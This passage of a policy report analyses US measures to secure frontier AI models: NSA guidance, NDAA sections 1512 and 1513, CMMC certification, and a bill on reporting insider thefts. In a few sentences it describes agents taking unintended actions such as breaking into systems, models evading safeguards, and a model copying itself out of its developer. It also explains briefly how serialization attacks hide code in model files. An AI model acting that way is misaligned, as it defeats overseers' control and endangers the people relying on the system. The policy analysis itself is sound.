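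Section 6601 does not require companies to do anything. AGORA classes it as a measure that applies mainly to the government. A frontier developer that ignored the guidance and then lost its best model to a foreign spy would not have broken this law. However, the Pentagon's contract rules under sections 1512 and 1513 of the same defence act might make the guidance binding on some companies.

### What the NSA has published since

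The NSA has published a good deal about AI since December 2025, but none of it clearly fulfils section 6601. Its March 2026 paper on AI supply chains comes closest. The intended readers include developers and organisations that buy or deploy AI, according to TechInformed. The risks it covers include poisoned data, hidden backdoors in models and suppliers who reveal too little about what they provide, according to *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE. The NSA recommends checking that nobody has altered data or models, keeping registries of trusted models, testing regularly and listing each system's components in a "bill of materials".

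This overlaps with the section's instruction to look for weak points in the supply chain. But most of the measures CADE describes help an organisation avoid bringing in something harmful, and none is specifically about stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a frontier developer's weights.

The other publications are less relevant to the subject. In April the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber security agency and others in advising organisations on how to adopt AI agents carefully. In June the heads of the "Five Eyes" cyber agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action on AI and cyber risk, which the NSA lists among its news items. The September warning about distillation by Chinese companies does concern foreign copying, but it covers only that method.

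In October the NSA (2026) and its partners published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that the user did not intend, such as breaking into another system or moving sensitive data. Some of the precautions could also help against spies, but the guidance is about the model's own behaviour.

By then the centre was called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA's page of that name uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a general term for AI, not only for machines cleverer than people. The statute keeps the old name, which a Senate committee report was still using in August 2026.

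The centre has been renamed, but its mission has changed little. Its first guidance, in April 2024, was for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who were deploying AI built by others, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The NSA still describes the centre's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Frontier developers need different guidance. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the real risk to the country is the theft of models that companies have not released, and guidance for customers does not protect those models because nobody outside the company is using them yet.

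The NSA may be telling the developers more in private. In December it said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the developers' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the companies on a collective defence (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It also has a leading part in the government's voluntary testing of models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Some companies may already have classified guidance under section 6601. Without a public version or a duty to report, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the NSA has done.

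### Is guidance enough?

US agencies can issue guidance faster than binding rules, which they normally have to publish in draft and open to public comment first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA responded quickly in December 2026, publicly urging organisations to upgrade their encryption sooner than even the companies had expected, and followed this with specific instructions.

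But guidance comes quickly only if the agency makes it a priority. Almost a year after section 6601 became law, no public document clearly fulfilled its requirement. The encryption case shows why the delay matters. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it for its own code-breaking, and that the companies are responsible for their own security.

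The NSA also knows things that no company can find out on its own. *Beyond corporate promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the government's intelligence and long cybersecurity experience could help AI companies protect their systems. A developer can read about known hacking techniques, but it probably can't learn that a particular foreign service has begun recruiting people with a certain job title, or has found a way into a certain brand of network equipment. The sponsors made this case for giving the task to the NSA. In FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*, Kelly says the bill would prepare the agency "to spot attacks early".

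The most useful intelligence is often the hardest to publish, because publishing it reveals to the adversary what the NSA has noticed. The Senate bill would have had the NSA prepare classified material for briefing service providers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a newer bill that goes further, with a three-year pilot in which the centre would share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. This is probably a better use of the NSA's knowledge than general advice, since a company can use a warning about a current operation to decide what to look for that week.

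The NSA has a conflict of interest because it may want to conceal a flaw that it uses for spying. Government officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. S. 4615 would have the NSA evaluate whether that process is good enough at identifying AI vulnerabilities, and report to Congress. The bill would also revive the test-bed that Congress dropped in 2024 and extend it to testing models before release. Congress has until January 2027 to pass the bill.

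Guidance also burdens only the companies that choose to follow it, which is an advantage while experts still disagree about which defenses work against states. Companies could ignore guidance that recommended the wrong limit on outgoing data, but a law requiring every developer to adopt that limit would do harm.

Ignorance is only part of the reason for weak security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but gives two reasons they will still spend too little on security. First, others bear much of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

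Even excellent advice from the NSA could leave both problems in place. If it recommended keeping a frontier developer's research on an isolated network, the security team would know what to do, but the chief executive would still have to accept slower research while competitors carried on as before. Anthropic gave much the same reason for presenting some of its security goals as recommendations for the whole industry instead of its own promises. Guidance might help a little by giving customers and insurers an official standard to ask about, but only if they can see it, and section 6601 allows it to be secret.

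*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), an article on the legal website Just Security, argues that the government must treat the security of frontier developers as its own national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". This rejects the assumption behind a purely advisory law such as section 6601, which leaves the decision to developers and gives them better information for making it if the NSA does its work well.

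Their proposals are addressed to the president, not Congress. An executive order could tell the NSA to finish the guidance by a certain date and publish as much of it as possible, which would fix some of the section's omissions with little effort. Federal agencies could also require better security from the AI companies they buy from. But a developer that didn't need the government's business could still ignore the guidance.

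## Security rules for AI bought by the US military: sections 1512 and 1513

Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA goes further than the NSA's guidance, because it would make security a condition of selling AI to the Pentagon. It is the most detailed AI security mandate that Congress has enacted. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. Both sections became law on 18 December 2025. Many recent documents call the Pentagon the Department of War, a secondary name used under a September 2025 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

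### A policy for the Pentagon's own AI

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must address tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks, supply chain attacks, serialization attacks, data leakage and model extraction.

A serialization attack hides a program inside a model file. Software saves a model by "serializing" it, or turning it into a stream of bytes that another computer can load. Some common file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. An analyst who downloads and opens a free model could therefore give an attacker control of a Pentagon machine before even using the model. Formats that hold only numbers avoid this problem, so a policy could stop many of these attacks by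 banning formats that can hold instructions.

Data leakage means that a model reveals information that should stay private. A model trained on sensitive reports may repeat passages from them, or an assistant with access to stored files may quote one to someone who has no right to see it. Model extraction means reconstructing a private model by studying its answers. Distillation is one form, and attackers may also try to work out the model's design or some of its weights.

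The list of seven threats doesn't include the most obvious attack, in which a hacker or an employee copies the model's weights. The Pentagon can still cover it, because the seven threats are only examples and section 1513 mentions theft.

Section 1512 also calls for staff training and for standards on testing, auditing and monitoring AI. The Secretary had until 31 August 2026 to review the department's existing practices and report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Among other things, the report must identify security gaps and any new powers or money the Pentagon needs. It must also assess the risks of AI software that staff use without permission, including models from the countries targeted by the bills to keep Chinese-made models out of government systems.

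### How section 1513 would bind contractors

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of physical and digital security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It therefore covers sabotage, which RAND left out of its study of model weights.

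The protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. This is a sensible test, because a thief who took a frontier model's weights would get all of its capabilities, even if a Pentagon office used the model only to draft routine emails.

The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems that are likely to attract attackers. The strictest requirements must give these systems protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Like RAND's upper security levels, this top tier is meant to protect against "highly capable cyber threat actors". But Congress didn't say how capable those attackers are, and it defined the protection only by comparison with national security systems.

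The comparison to national security systems is practical because the government already has rules for those systems and people who know how to apply them. But the rules may fit AI poorly in places. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data protects model weights because they are so large, and a standard written for ordinary secret files might not include one. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to design any extra requirements to apply to all its software where feasible, but allows components made specifically for highly capable AI.

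To make the framework binding on companies, the Secretary must also amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the purchasing rules that supply the standard clauses in defence contracts, "or take other similar action". The clauses must fit each company's role, so a firm that only stores a model would face different requirements from the firm that trained it.

While writing these requirements, the Secretary must weigh how much they would slow AI development and deployment against how much they would reduce security risks. The requirements should also allow "trade space analysis", a procurement term for comparing how much of one goal a buyer would give up to get more of another. For example, the Pentagon might accept a later delivery date to get tighter control over who can copy the weights.

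*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the framework and the contract rules have no deadline. Congress told the Pentagon to include a timetable in the framework, which leaves the department to set its own deadlines.

### Which companies the definitions reach

A "covered entity" is any organisation that has a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI that the department has acquired. This includes cloud companies as well as developers. The technology they must protect includes the source code, weights, training data and testing software, along with "details of any methods and algorithms" used to develop the system. This is broad enough to cover training methods that researchers carry in their heads.

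A frontier developer with no defence contract, including one that sells only to civilian agencies, has no duties under section 1513, however dangerous its models would be in foreign hands. A developer with a defence contract may also own models that the Pentagon hasn't acquired, and these may include its best, unreleased ones. It could guard last year's model to military standards and keep a much stronger one on a less secure network. If the two models shared training code, the rules would protect the code, but probably not the newer weights.

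The rules may also not cover a developer's suppliers, such as the contractor involved in the Mythos Preview incident, because suppliers do not necessarily have an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could fix this with a clause requiring its contractors to impose the same terms on their subcontractors.

Crowell & Moring expect the rules to influence security standards in the general market because of the Pentagon's buying power. This is plausible if a company uses the same weights for the military and the public, since protecting every copy may be easier than running two systems. However, the company might instead build a separate, heavily guarded installation for the Pentagon and leave its other copies where they are. A thief would then target a less protected copy. The definition covers the acquired system's weights without distinguishing between copies, so the Pentagon could require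 protection for all of them, but it would have to say so in the contract.

### No public results by the deadlines

The section 1512 policy and a progress update on section 1513 were due on 16 June 2026, and the section 1512 report was due on 31 August. As of early December, none of the three appears to be public.

This doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed the deadlines. The update and the report were for congressional committees, and Congress didn't require the department to publish them. The policy could be an internal document. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due.

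Public information is also lacking on other AI provisions of the same act. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the legal think tank LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had created an advanced AI committee due by 1 April. They recommend that Congress require regular briefings in such laws. Section 1533, on assessing the Pentagon's AI models, already requires a briefing within 30 days of certain milestones. Section 1513 requires only the June update, so congressional committees that want more information must now ask for it.

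### CMMC, the system Congress chose to extend

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build, as far as feasible, on its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC's record is therefore the best evidence of how the Pentagon might enforce AI security.

CMMC exists because contractors had not consistently protected certain information as they had agreed to. Government rules have required this protection since 2016, and the Pentagon's inspector general found the inconsistency in 2019, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. CMMC, which the Pentagon designed with three levels, mostly requires contractors to prove that they follow the existing rules.

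| Level | Information on the contractor's systems | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified government information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical information of the same kind | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

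In a Level 2 self-assessment, a company checks itself against the 110 requirements and enters the result in a Pentagon database. For certification, it hires an outside firm to do the same check, and the firm issues a certificate if the company passes. In both cases, a senior official must affirm every year that the company still complies. A company without the level a contract requires can't win it.

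A contractor takes a greater risk by lying about its security than by failing to meet the requirements. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a company that sells compliance software, describes one such case against LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor. Government assessors gave LOGZONE a score of minus 170, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly submitted false claims on two Navy contracts while failing to meet their security requirements. In *AI supply chain and security*, the law firm Freshfields expects much the same pattern of enforcement for military AI.

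The alleged failures at LOGZONE lasted from May 2021 to March 2025. Such a settlement may deter other companies, but if a foreign state had copied a frontier model in that time, no payment could have recovered it. Checks that find weaknesses before a theft are therefore far more useful for protecting model weights than penalties afterwards.

CMMC also covers only information that the government supplies or that a company creates for the government. The official definition for Level 2, which GAO quotes, excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems and that has no such link to the government, which will usually include a commercial model's weights. A developer could therefore be certified for the network where it reads Pentagon documents while keeping its weights on another network that no assessor has examined. To carry out section 1513, the Pentagon would have to change what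 CMMC protects as well as add stricter requirements.

### Why the Pentagon suspended outside checks

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in phases. Self-assessment began on 10 November 2025. Phase II, due a year later, would have required certification by an outside firm for many contracts, and checks by the Pentagon's own assessors would have followed in November 2027. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and ordered a 60-day review of the whole scheme.

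The first of the two main reasons officials gave was cost. Secureframe reports that the Pentagon took its figures from the Small Business Administration, which estimated that outside certification costs a small company about $593,800 and self-assessment about $388,600. By those figures, dropping the outside check would save around $205,000, or about a third of the total. Most of the expense comes from meeting and documenting requirements that are still in force.

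The second was a shortage of assessors. More than 100,000 companies needed certification, and only about 100 firms were approved to provide it, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters that the math didn't work. Assessors had issued 1,074 certificates by the end of March 2026 and about 2,000 by mid-August, an increase of roughly 200 a month. Each certificate lasts three years, but certifying 100,000 companies at that rate would take about 40 years.

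In March, GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation and suspended the requirement four months later.

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessors, argues that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It says assessment capacity was growing fast enough to meet demand by the end of 2028. It has an obvious interest in third-party verification, but the inspector general's findings support its view that self-assessment failed before. The Cyber AB also reports that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside checks that followed. It says security staff have a conflict of interest because any fault they report to their bosses may look like their own poor performance.

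Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also defended the scheme in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), arguing that this was "not the moment to loosen the standard".

Davies replies that a certificate shows only whether a company complied on the day of the check. "Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said, quoted in Harper (2026), *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. This fair criticism is a reason to check more often, and section 1513 itself calls for continuous monitoring. The suspension, however, means fewer outside checks in the meantime. The Department of War's *About CMMC* page says that CMMC may now require only self-assessments at the two lower levels, alongside "select government-led assessments".

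The contractors must still follow the 110 requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The reporting duty overlaps with the Banks-Gillibrand bill on reporting thefts and insider threats. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) argue in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that the suspension raises a contractor's legal risk, because the company has no independent record to support what its executive signs.

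Some large contractors have also made their own demands. Before the suspension, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that needed certification to prove they had it by 30 July, and the Pentagon's order did not require it to withdraw the demand. Congress has considered paying for checks instead of dropping them. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would offer small companies and new entrants grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments. The programme's $50 million could fund 500 companies at the maximum amount.

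The Pentagon's review has not yet restored the outside checks. In late October its task force set out short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### What the suspension means for AI developers

The reasons for suspending Phase II hardly apply to frontier developers. There are only a handful, so a shortage of assessors for 100,000 companies doesn't have to delay their checks. A $593,800 assessment would cost very little compared with training a frontier model, though the strictest protections would cost far more than an assessment. The Pentagon could exempt small suppliers and still inspect the few companies whose models foreign states most want.

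But the suspension also removed the most relevant part of the scheme, the 24 extra requirements at Level 3. These are meant to counter "advanced persistent threats", skilled attackers, often working for states, who get into a network and stay there. The Pentagon told its contracting officers to remove Level 3 requirements from current tenders and, over time, from existing contracts. Section 1513 calls for an even higher tier, but the scheme now stops at Level 2 and relies mainly on companies' own statements that they comply.

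The Pentagon would also need people who can judge whether a developer's defences work. CMMC assessors know how to check the 110 requirements, but that doesn't qualify them to test whether someone could smuggle weights out of a data centre. The government's specialists in national security systems may be better suited to assess the top tier.

### Speed, cost and the Pentagon's bargaining power

Section 1513 leaves the balance between speed and security to the Secretary, Pete Hegseth. In an AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) The strategy also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows the adoption of AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, contrasts the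 memo's demand for wartime speed with the binding security duties in the NDAA.

Basumallik and colleagues take the memo as a sign of how the Pentagon will probably strike the balance. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, is more optimistic about cybersecurity and sees it as one area where Congress and the Pentagon agree. Hegseth has included AI "employed securely" in the department's definition of responsible AI. And the line about alignment concerns models that misbehave, so accepting that risk doesn't mean accepting the risk of theft. The Pentagon's treatment of CMMC is probably better evidence than either statement. When security requirements threatened to slow purchasing, the Pentagon kept them but dropped most of the checks.

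There is good reason to consider the delays that security rules could cause. The strongest protections would restrict how researchers work, and Pentagon rules that made a model much worse or much later could leave soldiers with inferior tools. But if the United States is a year ahead and a rival steals the weights of its best model, it immediately loses much of that lead. Section 1513 requires the Secretary to consider how security rules affect American "technological leadership", which theft could damage more than a few months' delay.

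The cost clause may not allow the Secretary to abandon the top tier. That clause applies to the contract rules, but a separate provision says that the Secretary "shall ensure" that the framework imposes requirements on contractors, the strictest of them similar to the protections for national security systems. The Secretary could still define the top tier so narrowly that few models qualified, or take years to write the rules.

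CMMC took almost six years to get from a defence act passed in December 2019 to contracts in November 2025. On the same schedule, section 1513 would first bind a company in late 2031. The Pentagon can move faster. In February 2026 it reorganised its cybersecurity clauses through a "class deviation", an instruction to contracting officers to depart from the standard purchasing rules. The words "other similar action" in section 1513 seem to allow the Pentagon to use a class deviation again, or to put special terms in the contracts of a few frontier developers.

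Even then, a developer could refuse the security terms. The Pentagon can replace most small suppliers one at a time, but only a few companies make frontier models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its procurement so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. It would struggle to do that if it turned away every developer that won't accept expensive security terms. Basumallik and colleagues mention that the Pentagon and Anthropic had already clashed over contract terms in February. If a similar dispute led a developer to give up its defence work, the security duties in section 1513 would no longer apply to its new models.

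The Pentagon would have more leverage if at least one leading developer accepted the terms, because it could then award that company the contracts and let the others decide whether to do the same.

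## The Banks-Gillibrand bill on reporting thefts and insider threats

Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys, but a contractor could meet every standard and still have a model stolen by an employee. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill would require large AI contractors to disclose who has access to their models and to report a theft to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

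The bill's sponsors stress different dangers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, quotes Banks on adversaries working to "steal our most sensitive technology and exploit any weak link". Gillibrand complains that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The bill covers both the theft of models by spies and models that misbehave on their own.

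### Why insiders are a separate problem

Many security measures make it hard for a hacker to get into a developer's network, but an employee is already inside, with a working password and a good reason to open the files. Copying a document for work can look exactly like copying it for a competitor.

The best-documented case in AI involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former software engineer at Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying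 and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, about 22 months after he began the uploads.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but on 20 August a federal judge overturned part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret conviction. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

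Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on four entities linked to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. China's government strongly objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

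A feeble theft went on for almost a year at one of the world's richest technology companies, so a careful one might go on for longer. The acquittal also shows how hard it is to prove that a foreign state is behind an insider. A reporting rule avoids this difficulty if the loss must be reported no matter who the thief was working for.

### Which contractors would report, and what

The bill would cover companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more and meet certain other conditions. Vincent reports that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth "up to" $200 million. If the threshold applies to a contract's maximum value, all four contracts meet it. If it applies to money spent, a company could stay below it for years even if the military used its model every day.

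As with section 1513, the Banks-Gillibrand bill might no longer cover a developer that lost its defence business. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks, but not with Anthropic, because of their dispute. The bill's threshold also leaves out small suppliers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead have certain developers report to the Secretary of Commerce.

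An earlier Gillibrand bill defined the covered companies differently. Its text, U.S. Senate (2026), defines a "covered contractor" as any entity that develops or provides a frontier model for the Pentagon under an AI contract, and sets no minimum value for such a contract. Defense One (2026) reported that these contractors would have to rapidly report incidents such as data poisoning or the theft of weights. Reportable thefts include cases in which a model acts autonomously, so a model that copied itself out of the company would probably count.

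Under the October bill, large contractors would have to tell the Pentagon about:

- their security policies, practices and measures
- who has access to the weights and to training
- suspected material incidents that affect the technology's security, integrity or availability
- unauthorised access to data or models, and any theft or sabotage of them
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or otherwise behaved in a "concerning" way

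The Pentagon would learn more from disclosures about who can access a model's weights than from incident reports alone. An official who knows that 400 people can copy the weights can ask why before anyone steals them. But the same information would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe or threaten, and the Pentagon would hold it for several leading developers at once. It would need to guard these disclosures about as carefully as the developers guard their weights, or ask for numbers and job titles instead of names.

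The bill may not cover thefts like Ding's. He took documents rather than a model, and the bill's main example of an urgent incident is the theft of weights. Stolen plans for an AI supercomputer might not count as "data or models", although they could help a rival train many models. The regulations could fix this by explicitly covering training methods, as section 1513 does, and hardware designs.

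### When the clocks start

The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the regulations. Contractors would then face three recurring deadlines.

| What the contractor must do | Time allowed | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights | 72 hours | When the company discovers the incident |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model | 7 days | When the company discovers that the issue is material |
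| Certify that its disclosures are still accurate and complete | At most 90 days | At the previous certification |

Companies and the Pentagon will probably disagree about the meaning of "discovery". Suppose that monitoring software flags an unusual file transfer at 6 p.m. on a Friday. An analyst first reads the alert at 9 a.m. on Monday, and at noon on Thursday the security team concludes that an employee has copied the weights. The 72 hours could end at any of three times:

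- on Monday at 6 p.m., if the software's alert counts as discovery
- on Thursday at 9 a.m., if discovery means that a person has seen the alert
- on Sunday at noon, if the company must first be sure of what happened

The strictest reading would require the company to report before it knew whether anything was wrong, and the Pentagon would receive many false alarms. A company could use the loosest reading to delay its report by prolonging the investigation. The regulations could start the reporting period when the company has good reason to suspect a theft, and allow a short first report that the company corrects later.

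Even under the strictest reading, a report would often come too late to stop a theft in progress, because a thief can copy out a large model over a fast connection in less than a day. The report would mainly help limit the damage. The Pentagon could check its own copy of the model for tampering, warn other contractors about the method, and prepare for an adversary that has the same model.

The word "material" gives companies more discretion, because the seven days start only when the company discovers that a problem is material. A company might know about a flaw for months before deciding that it is. Users constantly find new jailbreaks, and many fall somewhere between trivial ones, such as making a military assistant swear, and clearly serious ones, such as making it reveal stored files to the wrong person. The company may also be reluctant to judge a flaw material if doing so could lose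 it a contract.

US securities rules have the same problem and partly address it. A listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The Pentagon could add a similar condition or list kinds of flaws that always count as material.

A harder problem is that both reporting deadlines favour a company that doesn't look for incidents. A developer with excellent monitoring will find and report more incidents than one with poor monitoring, so it may seem less secure. The required disclosure of security practices helps, since a developer that reports no incidents but has hardly any monitoring should worry the Pentagon more than one that reports several.

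### What could happen to a contractor that stays silent

The reporting duties would bind contractors through Pentagon regulations, so if a contractor failed to report, the Pentagon's most direct response would be to end its contract or refuse to renew it. As with section 1513, that threat is weaker when only a few companies can supply frontier models.

The 90-day certification may turn out to be a stronger incentive than either deadline. A company that doesn't report a theft can argue that it hadn't discovered the theft yet or hadn't thought it serious. But if it certifies its disclosures as complete while its managers know otherwise, it has made a false statement to a paying customer. If the statement was material to its payments, the company could face a claim under the False Claims Act, the law used against LOGZONE. Managers couldn't protect the company by not asking their security team,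 because the law also covers recklessness. The law wouldn't punish a company that honestly failed to notice a theft.

### Vetting staff and limiting access

The other half of the bill is voluntary guidance. It might resemble the guidance proposed in an amendment that Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered to the House defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary 180 days to publish advice on reducing insider threats at AI contractors. The advice would have to identify the roles and systems that need extra protection, and cover staff vetting, access controls, auditing and the detection of unusual behaviour. Contractors would not have to adopt any of it.

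Jackson's amendment has no minimum contract value, so it would apply to many more companies than the Banks-Gillibrand bill but require less of them. Oddly, the first guidance would be due six months before the Pentagon had to finish assessing the risks, although the Secretary would then have to update it to reflect the assessment. Congress would receive a report by 1 July 2028.

Vetting is the most contentious part. Banks has voiced particular concern about Chinese nationals who work in American AI laboratories, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The concern has some basis, because China's government can pressure citizens abroad through their relatives at home. But if developers treated every Chinese researcher as a suspect, some of the best would leave or never come, and some might end up working for the Chinese companies that the policy was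 meant to hold back.

Nationality is also a poor predictor of theft. Screening by citizenship would have flagged Ding, but also many colleagues who took nothing, and it would miss an American who might steal to pay gambling debts. Ding's behaviour was far more informative, since he uploaded thousands of confidential pages to a personal account and started a competing company while still employed. Monitoring large transfers and checking outside business interests could catch such conduct in any employee. These checks also carry less legal risk, because US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin and voluntary guidance would not create an exception.

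Strict vetting is easiest when few people need it. At RAND's SL3, at most 20 people can copy the weights. A developer could investigate them thoroughly without changing how it hires everyone else, although limiting access to weights would not have stopped Ding.

### Whistleblowers as another source of reports

The Banks-Gillibrand bill relies on companies to report their own failures. Employees sometimes know about those failures earlier and have less reason to hide them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability". The term covers any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An employee whose company punished them for reporting such a lapse to the government or a supervisor could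 complain to the Labor Department and eventually sue.

This approach avoids disputes over what "discovery" and "material" mean, because an employee can report a weakness before anyone has exploited it. If a developer left its weights on a server that every engineer could reach, the 72-hour reporting period would not start until someone took them, but an engineer could report the problem the same day. The protection also doesn't depend on whether the employer sells to the Pentagon.

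Whistleblowing is much less dependable than a duty to report. Somebody has to notice the lapse and be willing to risk a career over it, and a lawsuit won years later may not make up for the lost job. Whistleblowing can also conflict with the measures against insiders. Monitoring software may be unable to distinguish an engineer who copies internal documents as evidence for a regulator from one who copies them for a competitor. Companies would need a way for employees to report lapses without taking files home, and a rule that security teams may not use monitoring to identify people who complain.

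### The 2027 defence act

The Banks-Gillibrand bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it or puts its text into another law, most obviously the NDAA for 2027. Fox's summary of Banks' remarks places the reporting rule "in the NDAA", but the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its June draft does not list one among its AI measures, which include a central repository for incident reports and security standards for AI agents. Neither summary shows whether the negotiators kept a reporting rule for contractors in the final text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Some differences between the House and Senate remained that day, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

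Section 1501 of an earlier House Armed Services Committee print took a different approach to reporting. It would have set up a programme for Pentagon and contractor staff to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside its approved limits or performing materially worse. Theft fits this definition poorly, because copying a model doesn't change how well it works. The weakness that made the theft possible might still count as a vulnerability.

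The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also published a proposed amendment that would stop the Pentagon from buying AI from any contractor that didn't provide a list of the system's components. The contractor would have to be able to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request. The list could help the Pentagon trace a tampered component but would reveal little about employees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the negotiated bill, includes a pilot programme in section 234 for automated data security tools for AI systems. These tools typically find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can open it. They could help the Pentagon notice when too many people have access to a model, but the pilot wouldn't require a developer to report that one of those people had stolen it.

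## Published security plans and outside audits: from California to the FRONTIER Act

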